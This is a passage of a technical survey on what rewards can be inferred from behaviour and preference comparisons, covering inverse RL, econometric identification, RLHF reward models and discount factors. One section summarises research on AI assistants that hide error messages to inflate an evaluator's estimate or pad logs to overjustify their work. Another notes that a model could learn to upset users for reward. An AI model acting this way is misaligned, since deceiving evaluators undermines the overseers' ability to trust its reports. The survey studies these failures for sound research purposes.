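| Reward function | Discount factor | Stays at Home | Stays at Work |
|---|---|---|---|
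| Myopic | 0.9 | 80% | 50% |
| Deposit of 100 | 0.9 | 80% | 50% |
| Myopic | 0.89 | 80% | 50% |
| Deposit of 100 | 0.89 | 50% | 80% |

The distance between these two rewards is 0 when the discount factor is 0.9, but 0.99 when the discount factor is 0.89. With a larger deposit, a smaller change in the discount factor would have the same effect.

Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid to illustrate a change in transition probabilities. An agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for every step that ends further right and −1 for every step that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. On the slippery grid, both give an average of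 1 for trying to move right, −1 for trying to move left and 0 for trying to move up or down. If the grid is no longer slippery and every step goes straight, moving right earns more under the first reward function, but moving left earns more under the second.

In both examples, the analyst can add a term to the reward that doesn't affect behaviour in the old setting but does in the new one. The data don't limit the size of this term, so it can outweigh the rest of the reward.

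### Measuring how far two environments overlap

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) obtain more encouraging results in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider noisy experts whose rewards depend only on the state and action and lie within known bounds. They call a recovered reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of environments if its optimal policy in each environment loses at most $\varepsilon$ under the true reward.

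They first show that the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues does not guarantee this when data are finite. Their example has two states, and the experts get a reward of 1 in the second state and 0 in the first. In one environment actions have no effect on the next state, and in another a single action slightly changes the odds of reaching each state. The rank condition holds, so perfect knowledge of both policies would rule out the reversed reward, which gives −1 in the second state. But the experts have so little influence over which state they reach that their behaviour is also almost optimal for the reversed reward, and an analyst with finite data might well accept it. In a third environment, where the agent has more control, the resulting policy would steer towards the first state, where the true reward is lower.

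Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the angles between the sets of undetectable changes to the reward in the two environments. In the Home and Work environment, these changes are constants and deposits. When the door works, a deposit of 1 leaves behaviour unchanged if it lowers the reward for going Home by 0.9, and raises the reward for staying there by 0.1 and for leaving by 1. When half of all attempts to leave fail, the reward for each attempt must rise by 0.55 instead. If we treat each deposit as a list of four reward changes and ignore constants, the angle between the two lists is 12 degrees. If only 5% of attempts fail, the rise is 0.955 and the angle is about 1 degree.

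With more states there are several such angles, called principal angles. The smallest is always zero because constants are undetectable everywhere. The second, $\theta_2$, is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. Suppose an analyst observes one expert in each of two environments and finds a reward under which neither falls short of the best possible return by more than $\hat\varepsilon$. The reward is then $\varepsilon$-transferable to every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, where

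$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. The more the two environments differ, the stronger the guarantee.

With a single expert, the guarantee covers only environments similar to the expert's own. The loss is then at most

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\right\},$$

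where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments and $D$ is the largest distance between two rewards within the bounds. In the Home and Work environment, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_{\max}$ are the same angle. Reducing the failure rate from 50% to 5% therefore has opposite effects on the two guarantees. A reward learned with the working door transfers better to the sticking one, since the second term in the bound becomes about 160 times smaller. But observing the agent with both doors is less informative, and the bound for two experts becomes about 160 times larger.

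The constants make both guarantees very loose. For two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, $\lambda = 1$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the proven ratio of $\varepsilon$ to $\hat\varepsilon$ is more than $10^{14}$. The ratio grows as the experts become less noisy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these are worst-case bounds and leave open when tighter bounds are possible.

In simulations, the angle was nevertheless a good guide to how well a learned reward transferred. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned a reward from two experts on a windy grid, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. They then tested it with a south wind and, separately, with no wind but with the actions reassigned to different directions. As they made the two experts' winds stronger, $\theta_2$ grew, the recovered reward came closer to the true one, and policies optimized for the recovered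 reward lost less true reward in both tests.

### Why the negative and positive results are compatible

Skalse and Abate's theorems about transition probabilities rely on successor redistribution and, as they note, don't apply if the reward depends only on the state and action. Shaping can still badly mislead an analyst in that case, as the myopic and deposit rewards do when the door begins to stick. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that a reward learned from one expert cannot transfer exactly to all nearby environments without further restrictions on the reward. Their guarantee for a single expert is possible because it allows some error.

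It also requires bounded rewards. The example with the discount factor needed a deposit of 100, and so a payment of 90 for going Home. If the analyst knew that every reward was between −2 and 2, the deposit could not exceed 2.6. Lowering the discount factor to 0.89 would then reduce the agent's reward by at most 0.026 per step, too little to change its behaviour much.

A STARC metric measures loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure absolute loss. If all policies have nearly the same value to the agent, a small error can reverse their order and put the recovered reward at STARC distance 1, even though the agent would lose very little by acting on it.

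Finally, Skalse and Abate's theorems cover every reward that fits the data, however implausible. In an appendix, they discuss the case where true rewards are usually simple, or zero for most transitions, and the analyst looks for a reward of the same kind. The recovered reward may then be close to the true one with high probability. But the analyst needs a reason from outside the data to believe that the true reward is of this kind.

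### Predictions that need no normalisation

Economists reached similar conclusions by asking which predictions about a policy change are the same for every payoff function that fits. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) start from an anchor action $J$ with unknown payoffs. Let $r_a$ be the list of payoffs for action $a$ in each state, and $P_a$ its matrix of transition probabilities. The observed choices imply

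$$r_a = A_a\,r_J + b_a, \qquad A_a = (I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_J)^{-1},$$

where the analyst can calculate $A_a$ and $b_a$ from the data. Only $r_J$ is unknown, so a prediction about behaviour is identified exactly when it does not depend on $r_J$.

The remaining ambiguity does not matter for predicting how choices change when a fixed amount is added to some payoffs. The data determine the differences in return between plans, and a fixed subsidy changes those differences by a known amount. Economists have used sequential decision models to study college tuition subsidies, payments for scrapping old cars and attendance bonuses for teachers in India. The data also identify the effect of removing an option if the transition probabilities of the remaining options stay the same.

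A percentage change usually fails the test, because its size depends on the original payoff. In the Home and Work example, suppose that the government wants to encourage people to go Home:

| Policy | Reward function | Stays at Home | Stays at Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Myopic | 80% | 50% |
| No change | Deposit of 10 | 80% | 50% |
| Bonus of 1 for going Home | Myopic | 69% | 40% |
| Bonus of 1 for going Home | Deposit of 10 | 69% | 40% |
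| Cost of going Home halved | Myopic | 76% | 47% |
| Cost of going Home halved | Deposit of 10 | 22% | 10% |

The penalty for going Home is 0.69 under the myopic reward and 9.69 under the deposit reward, so halving it is worth 0.35 under the first and 4.85 under the second.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated market that firms can enter and leave. An analyst who sets firms' fixed costs to zero will overestimate their profits, and must then overestimate entry costs and the sale value of a closing firm's assets to explain the observed choices. The fitted model matches past behaviour perfectly, but it exaggerates the effect of a subsidy that covers a percentage of entry costs, because the same percentage of an overestimated cost is worth far more. Setting the sale value to zero instead can make the predicted effect go in the wrong direction.

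Kalouptsidi and colleagues also examined the issue using data on American farmland. A 2013 study by Paul Scott had set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues rejected those restrictions, using land resale prices as evidence of what each field was worth to its owner. The model predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns with or without the restrictions. But for a fertiliser tax, which would raise the cost of replanting, the two versions predicted changes in different directions.

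If only the transition probabilities change, predictions are identified exactly when $A_a$ stays the same for every action. This happens only if the undetectable changes to the reward form the same subspace in the old and new environments, so that all principal angles between the two subspaces are zero. The same condition applies when the discount factor changes, but it then holds only if all actions have the same transition probabilities, a trivial case that Skalse and Abate's Theorem 54 excludes.

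Applied economists usually assume a formula for payoffs, which makes more predictions possible. A firm's profit might be a fixed amount that depends on whether the firm is already in the market, plus an amount that depends on demand. If demand varies enough, the data identify how profit depends on it, even though the fixed amounts remain unknown. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the effect of more volatile demand is then identified. They find that most published predictions about changes in transition probabilities are of this kind, so they are identified if the formula is correct.

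Measuring how much people gain or lose takes more than predicting their choices. The gain from a fixed subsidy is identified, but its size relative to people's original welfare is not. The bonus of 1 for going Home raises the value of being at Home by about 1.5 under both rewards. Under the deposit reward this is a 15% increase from 10, but under the myopic reward the value was originally zero, so a percentage increase has no meaning. Gao compares such percentages to describing a rise from 1°C to 11°C as an increase of 1,000%. On the Kelvin scale, the same change is an increase of 3.6%.

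*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports a 2017 result by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues that even a fixed subsidy can have unidentified effects when firms compete. Each firm's environment includes the behaviour of its rivals, which the subsidy changes. The firm's response to that change depends on its original payoffs, which cannot be identified from the data.

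### Transferring a normalised reward

When a prediction does depend on the normalisation, the analyst has to choose one and apply the normalised reward in the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posted in May 2026, gives a method for doing this with finite data. The analyst has an entropy-regularised expert's choices in a source environment and a sample of transitions from a target environment. Neither dataset includes rewards, and the transition probabilities, discount factor and noise level may differ between the environments. The analyst normalises the reward by fixing its average in each state, and wants the best policy for this normalised reward in the target environment.

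The obvious method first estimates the reward from the source data, then treats that estimate as correct when solving the target problem. Any error in solving the source equations therefore causes a proportional error in the target solution. The new method solves the equations for both environments together, as a minimax problem. It chooses value functions to satisfy the equations and a second set of functions to find where the equations fail most badly. The target problem then influences the source estimate, and the direct effect of errors in the source value function cancels to first order, so halving such an error cuts its direct effect to roughly a quarter instead of a half.

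Sampling error in the transitions of both environments remains. The theory also requires the source data to cover the states that the best target policy visits, which the two-stage method does not require. In experiments with a sepsis treatment simulator, the methods compared as the theory predicted.

With unlimited data, both methods converge to the same policy, so solving the two problems together does not reduce the ambiguity. In the Home and Work example, suppose the analyst wants to predict what happens when half of all attempts to leave Home fail. Both methods will eventually predict that the agent stays at Home 97% of the time if the analyst sets the payoff of staying to zero, but 77% if the analyst sets the payoff of moving to zero instead.

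## What do comparisons between trajectories reveal?

Besides observing what an agent does, an analyst can infer rewards by showing a person two trajectories and asking which is better. AI developers collect such comparisons on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fit a reward function to the comparisons and then train a system to maximise that reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Comparisons can also cover behaviour that a competent agent would never show, such as driving into a wall.

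### Returns, comparisons and lotteries

Suppose first that the person judges trajectories by their true return. Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data would leave undetermined even in unlimited amounts. A complete trajectory begins in one of the environment's starting states and never breaks off. A fragment can begin anywhere and may be a single step or even empty. In noisy comparisons, the person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 with probability

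$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,(G_1-G_2)\big)},$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns and $\beta$ is a known number that is larger for more consistent people.

| Data | What stays undetermined | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state | Such shaping leaves every return the same |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing | Comparing one step with an empty fragment gives that step's reward |
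| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state | Such shaping changes all returns by the same amount |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the unit of reward, and in some environments much more | Perfect answers give only an order |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least the unit and the same shaping as for noisy comparisons | Perfect answers give only an order |
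| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | The unit and the same shaping | Expected utility is unique except for its zero and unit |

None of these kinds of data can reveal the reward for a step that never appears in them, a further ambiguity that the table leaves out. Fragments exclude only impossible steps, while complete trajectories also exclude steps that the agent cannot reach from any starting state.

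Successor redistribution is not in the table, although it affects everything an analyst can infer from an agent's policy. An analyst who sees an agent buy a raffle ticket can infer only the ticket's expected reward, but a person who compares trajectories sees the result of the draw and can say whether winning is better than losing.

Comparisons are therefore more useful than behaviour when the environment changes. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so a reward learned from noisy comparisons of complete trajectories still leads to optimal policies when the transition probabilities change. This holds only if the discount factor stays the same and every step in the new environment was also reachable in the old one. The Home and Work example breaks the second condition when the door begins to stick, because a failed attempt to leave was impossible while the door worked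 and so nobody could judge one.

### A sure 2 or a coin toss

A person who makes mistakes reveals more about their reward function than one who never does. Suppose that each episode lasts one step and has three possible outcomes, with rewards of 3, 2 and 0. A person who never errs always ranks them in that order, but would give the same answers if the rewards were 3, 1 and 0.

Suppose the agent can choose either the middle outcome for certain or a coin toss between the other two, which is worth 1.5 on average. It should choose the middle outcome under the first set of rewards, where that outcome is worth 2, and the coin toss under the second, where the middle outcome is worth only 1. No number of error-free comparisons between certain outcomes can show which set of rewards is right.

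Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that the same problem can arise even when nothing is random, if all fragments have the same length. Suppose a walker can leave a park in one step through a gate, with a reward of −2, or in two steps along a path. People who compare single steps without error will report that each path step is better than the gate, whether the reward for each path step is −0.5 or −1.5. But the path is the better way out in the first case, and the gate is better in the second.

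Noisy answers do contain the missing magnitudes. With $\beta = 1$, the two sets of rewards for the three outcomes predict different frequencies:

| Comparison | Rewards 3, 2, 0 | Rewards 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the best outcome to the middle one | 73% | 88% |
| Prefers the middle outcome to the worst | 88% | 73% |

People make more mistakes when two trajectories are closer in value, so the frequency of mistakes measures the difference in value. The log odds of choosing one trajectory over the other equal $\beta$ times the difference in their returns, just as the log odds of a noisy agent's actions give differences in Q-values.

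As Skalse and colleagues stress, this works only because the analyst knows the exact form of the noise. If a person pressed the wrong button one time in ten, every comparison would come out 90 to 10 and would again reveal only the order. A smaller mistake about the noise distorts the results less. Suppose the person prefers one option 73% of the time in one comparison and 99.3% in another. The formula above implies that the second difference is five times as large as the first, but if the noise has a normal distribution, it is only four times as large.

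Lotteries provide the same information without relying on mistakes, because the analyst can vary the odds of the gamble until the person is indifferent between it and the middle outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of data together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each resolves something the other leaves open. In this example, one observed choice by an optimal agent between the sure outcome and the gamble would add the information missing from the perfect ranking.

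### What people judge when they see a fragment

People rarely compare complete trajectories, which may be very long. They usually see short clips, and it is not obvious that they judge a clip only by the rewards within it. Researchers have proposed three scores that people might use. For a fragment of $T$ steps that ends in state $s_T$, without discounting, they are:

| Model | Score of the fragment |
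|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$ |
| Cumulative advantage | $\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\big)$ |
| Bootstrapped return | Partial return plus $V(s_T)$ |

Each model replaces the difference in return in the formula for noisy comparisons with the difference between two scores. Partial return became the standard assumption after Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017. Knox and colleagues proposed cumulative advantage, which is zero if every action is optimal and negative otherwise. They call its negative the regret of the fragment. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy argue for bootstrapped return, in which $V(s_T)$ is the person's own, possibly mistaken, estimate of what will follow.

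Consider two delivery robots that lose 1 for every step until they arrive, so that the value of a position is minus its distance from the destination. Robot A starts ten steps away and takes two steps forward. Robot B starts three steps away, takes a step back and then returns to where it was. With $\beta = 1$, the models make three different predictions:

| Model | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that a person prefers A |
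|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Cumulative advantage | 0 | −2 | 88% |
| Bootstrapped return | −10 | −5 | 0.7% |

Partial return counts only the reward from each robot's two steps. Cumulative advantage favours A because it made no mistakes, although it remains far away. Bootstrapped return favours B because it ends up closer, even though it wasted both steps. When each move has only one possible result and the person's estimates are correct, the last two scores differ only by the value of the starting state, so they always rank fragments that start in the same place the same way.

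In 2022 Knox and colleagues tested the first two models on people. They taught online workers a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares, with rewards stated in dollars, and asked them to compare pairs of short fragments. After removing workers who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did, with an average prediction error (log loss) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for always guessing 50%. Neither model came close to predicting every answer.

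Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the fragment in which the vehicle's position improved more. This is evidence against partial return, but it can't distinguish regret from bootstrapped return, because the measure of improvement combined the values of the starting and final states.

### Separating goals from beliefs

If people do judge by partial return, their beliefs about the environment don't affect their choices, and noisy comparisons of fragments of any length reveal every reward. In practice the two fragments usually have the same length, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the comparison. As Knox and colleagues point out, the constant matters when the agent can end the episode. With 2 added to every reward in the delivery example, the best plan is never to arrive. One remedy is to include fragments that continue after the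 end of the episode with steps known to have zero reward.

Knox and colleagues prove that if a person compares fragments by regret, unlimited comparisons identify all the optimal policies, even if the person never errs. The optimal fragments are exactly those with zero regret, so they rank highest. If the data include every possible fragment, the analyst can tell which actions are optimal in every state. Any reward function that reproduces the ranking must make the same actions optimal.

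If the noise in the comparisons has a known form, they also reveal how much worse than optimal each action is. A Boltzmann-rational agent's policy reveals the same information and leaves the same ambiguity about the reward function.

An advantage depends on what the person believes will happen next. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot is in a corridor with treasure to its right and a wall at the left end. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, and so prefers a fragment in which it goes left. A learning algorithm that models the wall correctly, and treats the person as aware of it, will infer that the person wants the robot at the left end.

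With bootstrapped return, the learner fits both the reward $r$ and the person's estimate $V$, so it can attribute the person's mistake to $V$ instead of $r$. In the corridor, it finds that $V$ is high at the left end because the person expects the treasure to follow, while $r$ rewards only the treasure. Comparisons can separate the two functions because the estimates cancel when both fragments end in the same state, leaving only the rewards along the way. Some comparisons must also use fragments that start in different states, because otherwise a change in $V$ could offset potential shaping of $r$.

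Marklund and Van Roy's theorem assumes that some reward function, without discounting, represents the person's preferences between lotteries over endless trajectories. It also assumes that the person judges a fragment by imagining how it will continue under some policy and some transition probabilities. The imagined policy and probabilities may be wrong, but how often the continuation visits each state in the long run must not depend on where it starts. Under these assumptions, if a pair of functions $r$ and $V$ fits all the comparisons, the reward function $r$ ranks the lotteries over endless trajectories as the person does.

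They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid, one of whom believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step fragments to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Larger differences in $V$ slowed learning because they outweighed the rewards. Comparing fragments that ended in the same state largely avoided this.

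A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can also learn from people who judge by partial return, because partial return is bootstrapped return with $V$ equal to zero everywhere. Assuming partial return when people judge by bootstrapped return does more harm. Suppose one action earns 0 and leads to a state that the person values at 1, and another earns 0.5 and leads to a state valued at −1. The person will usually prefer the first, so a learner that assumes partial return and sees this pair often enough will wrongly conclude that the first action has the higher reward.

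But if people judge by regret and have false beliefs, a learner that assumes bootstrapped return fails, as do learners based on the other two models. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting state, which would make regret a special case when transitions are deterministic. In such environments, however, the two state terms could absorb any potential shaping, so the comparisons would no longer determine the reward.

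### Mistaking advantages for rewards

If people judge trajectories by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return, the learner finds the optimal advantage function and treats it as the reward, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. For the agent that earns 1 for staying at Home, the learned reward is the earlier system of fines for leaving Home or staying at Work.

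Treating advantages as rewards is mostly harmless in the original environment. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, so the agent's future total can never exceed zero. At any discount factor, the agent therefore does best by choosing the action with the highest advantage, which is the action that was already optimal. In a new environment, the advantages can mislead the agent because they reflect the consequences that each action had in the original one.

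With fragments of equal length, the learner may find the advantages plus some constant, which is again a danger if the result is used as a reward. If the constant is positive, the agent can gain by looping forever, and if it is negative, the agent may rush to end the episode. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations comparing agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest score. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of them, the better agent was predictable from whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total and whether the true goal required the episode to end. When the fragments included steps after the end of the episode, the highest score in each state moved closer to zero but did not reach it.

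### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The models so far assume that the person sees every state and action in a fragment. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the case where the person sees only part of it. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean that it attempted nothing or that it hid a failure.

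Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator forms beliefs about what happened and compares expected returns under those beliefs. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything then learns how good each trajectory looks. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the state fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks best but is not truly best must have at least one of two faults compared with a truly optimal policy. The first is deceptive inflation, in which the policy leads the evaluator to overestimate its return by more, as when an assistant hides errors. The second is overjustification, in which the policy gives up some return so that the evaluator underestimates it by less, as when an assistant fills the log with unwanted details to prove that it did the work.

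A learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs can learn more about the return from the comparisons. Apart from adding a constant, a change in the return then goes undetected only if some reward function for individual states produces it and it averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for everything the evaluator might see. If only a change of zero meets both conditions, the comparisons determine the return up to a constant.

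Suppose an evaluator compares building jobs. They can see whether the visible work is tidy and whether the job included wiring, but not whether the wiring is good. They believe that the wiring is good 90% of the time when the rest is tidy, and 30% of the time when it isn't. Their comparisons show that including wiring adds 8 to the expected return of a tidy job and subtracts 4 from that of an untidy one. Writing $g$ and $b$ for the rewards of good and bad wiring, relative to none, we have

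$$0.9g + 0.1b = 8, \qquad 0.3g + 0.7b = -4,$$

so $g = 10$ and $b = -10$. The evaluator has never seen any wiring, but the comparisons reveal what they think of it. Their beliefs don't have to be right, as long as the learner knows what they are.

If the evaluator believed that 90% of wiring was good however the rest of the house looked, both comparisons would give the first equation. Rewards of 10 for good wiring and −10 for bad would fit, but so would 0 for good and 80 for bad, and an agent trained on the second pair would choose bad wiring.

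The software example has the same problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the comparisons determine only an average of the two rewards. But in the example with the overlong log, the comparisons determine the return, because no sum of rewards for individual states can produce the only change that the evaluator's beliefs would hide. In four simulated cases from these two examples, the standard method never found the best policy. A method that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three, though one of these successes was luck because the return was still ambiguous.

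In practice the learner will know the evaluator's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the comparisons determine the return, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. How small the errors in the beliefs must be depends on how much the beliefs vary. If the learner thinks the first figure is 80% instead of 90%, it infers rewards of 12.8 for good wiring and −11.2 for bad, which are still roughly right. But if the evaluator's true figures were 90% and 85%, the same mistake would give 4 for good wiring and 24 for bad.

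### Reward models for language models

When developers apply these methods to a language model, the prompt plays the part of the state and the model's answer is the action. A person sees two answers to the same prompt $x$ and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)}.$$

Adding a number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes the rewards of both answers equally, so it cancels when they are compared. The comparisons therefore fix only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gives 5 to a recipe and 2 to a legal letter written for a different prompt, the scores do not show that the recipe is better. Likewise, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the comparisons cannot identify the weight of a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length. Liu and colleagues advise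 imposing a normalisation or using the scores only to compare and rank answers.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot determine a constant added to the reward of every answer to that prompt. This is harmless if each prompt is a separate task, because no answer affects which prompt comes next. In a conversation, however, the next prompt depends on the last answer. Adding 5 to the reward for every answer to an upset user would not change any comparison, but a system that maximised its total reward over the conversation would learn to upset people.

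Developers have often avoided this problem by training the model to maximise the score of each answer on its own, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox and colleagues say this decision is unexplained if the scores are rewards, since rewards should add up over a conversation. But if people judge answers by regret, the scores are advantages, and choosing the answer with the highest score is correct.

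A reward model of this standard kind also assumes that comparisons are equally noisy for all answers. Some answers divide people more than others, so newer models learn a noise level for each. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, analyse models in which the worth of an answer varies between judgements, following a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability of preferring the first answer is then

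$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution, not a potential. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this probability the same. In the standard model, the fixed noise sets the unit of reward, but here even the unit is lost. Since people compare only answers to the same prompt, the unit could differ from one prompt to the next.

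Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity by also asking whether each answer, judged alone, exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. They call these thresholds anchors. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points at which $\Phi$ equals the probabilities of exceeding the two. Then $r - \tau_1 = s z_1$ and $r - \tau_2 = s z_2$, which gives

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

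For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer exceeds 0 in 84% of judgements and 1 in 16%, then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ about −1, so $r$ and $s$ are both 0.5. One threshold would not be enough, because it gives one equation for two unknowns. The thresholds must also mean the same thing for every prompt. In their experiments on existing datasets, Fang and colleagues derived the threshold labels from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges, so the scale they recovered partly depends on those models.

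Pooling comparisons from several people can cause a worse problem, in which no reward function fits the data. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three answers, in which two thirds of comparisons favour the first over the second, two thirds the second over the third, and two thirds the third over the first. This happens, for instance, if three people rank the answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. To fit these proportions, the preferred answer in each pair would need a reward higher by $\log 2 = 0.69$. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero because they lead from the first answer back to itself. The best-fitting reward treats all three answers as equally good, although none of the three people is indifferent between them.

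Dong and colleagues show that such cycles can become more visible when a reward model represents the answers in more detail. A coarse representation may treat two of the three answers as identical, which hides the cycle but also discards a real preference. A finer one distinguishes them, but then no single score can reproduce all the comparisons. In their experiments, the total error was often smallest at an intermediate level of detail.

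People may also decline to choose because each option is better in some respect. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, infer a separate reward for each objective from comparisons in which people may answer "incomparable". In their model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum and spread of the differences between the two trajectories across objectives. With three objectives, differences of 3, 0 and 0 have the same sum and spread as differences of −1, 2 and 2. The model therefore predicts the same probabilities in both cases, although the first trajectory is worse on one objective in the second case and on none in the first.

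## What if the agent's discounting is unknown or not exponential?

Most results so far assume that the analyst knows the agent's discount factor, but nobody observes it directly. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, report that empirical researchers usually fix it at a plausible value, such as 0.95. Estimates vary a lot between populations and kinds of choice, so a value borrowed from another study may be far off.

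### Patience and reward can offset each other exactly

A construction in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Schiraldi and Levy, 2020) shows why choices alone cannot reveal the discount factor. A patient agent's Q-function becomes the immediate reward of a second agent, whose discount factor is zero. The second agent ignores the future, so its Q-values equal its rewards. Both agents therefore have the same Q-values and behave identically. In the Home and Work example, an agent with a discount factor of zero and the deposit reward's four Q-values as its rewards makes the same choices as the patient agent with the deposit reward.

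Rust proved in 1994 that choices don't identify the discount factor, and Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that an anchor doesn't help. Once the analyst has fixed the payoff of one action in each state, every discount factor from 0 up to (but not including) 1 comes with exactly one reward function that fits. If staying pays zero in both places, the Home and Work record gives:

| Assumed discount factor | Reward for leaving Home | Reward for going Home |
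|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.86 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | −5.62 | 4.23 |

The agent's inferred dislike of leaving Home is three times as strong if the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9 rather than 0.5, and the analyst cannot tell from the recorded choices which value is right.

### Variables that change only the future

Economists often try to measure patience by finding something that changes the rewards people can expect later but not the reward they get today. The assumption that today's reward stays the same is called an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord give an example from Medicare Part D, the American public drug insurance program. In the data that Finkelstein and colleagues studied in 2015, patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs while their total spending for the year was between \$275 and \$2,510, then the full cost until the total reached \$5,726. A patient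 who ignores the future cuts back only when the price rises, while a forward-looking patient who is close to the \$2,510 threshold late in the year cuts back earlier. The exclusion restriction here is that a prescription is worth the same to a patient at any two spending levels below the threshold.

Abbring and Daljord turn such a restriction into an equation with the discount factor as its only unknown. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$, that the anchor action $J$ pays zero everywhere, and that action $a$ has the same unknown reward in states $s_1$ and $s_2$. For any candidate $\gamma$, the anchor equation gives a value function $V_\gamma$. Write

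$$D_\gamma(s) = \sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a) - P(s'\mid s,J)\big)\,V_\gamma(s')$$

for how much better the future looks after $a$ than after $J$. The log odds of choosing $a$ over $J$ are the reward for $a$ plus $\gamma D_\gamma(s)$. Subtracting one state's log odds from the other's removes the reward:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s_1)}{\pi(J\mid s_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s_2)}{\pi(J\mid s_2)} = \gamma\,\big(D_\gamma(s_1) - D_\gamma(s_2)\big).$$

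For example, suppose a café gives a free coffee for every two stamps on a loyalty card. Each day a customer either walks past, which pays zero and leaves the card unchanged, or goes in. A paid coffee is worth the same to the customer with no stamps as with one. The customer goes in on 20% of days with no stamps, 30% with one stamp and 42% with a full card. By the anchor equation, each state is worth $-\log(\text{probability of walking past})/(1-\gamma)$, so the condition becomes

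$$0.539 = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(0.545 - 2\times 0.357 + 0.223\big),$$

which gives a discount factor of 0.91. If the customer went in on 50% of days with a full card, the answer would be 0.73. The free coffee would then be worth more, and it would take less patience to explain why the customer speeds up as the card fills. Rossi used the same idea in a 2018 study of petrol stations' reward points.

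### Why a restriction may leave several values

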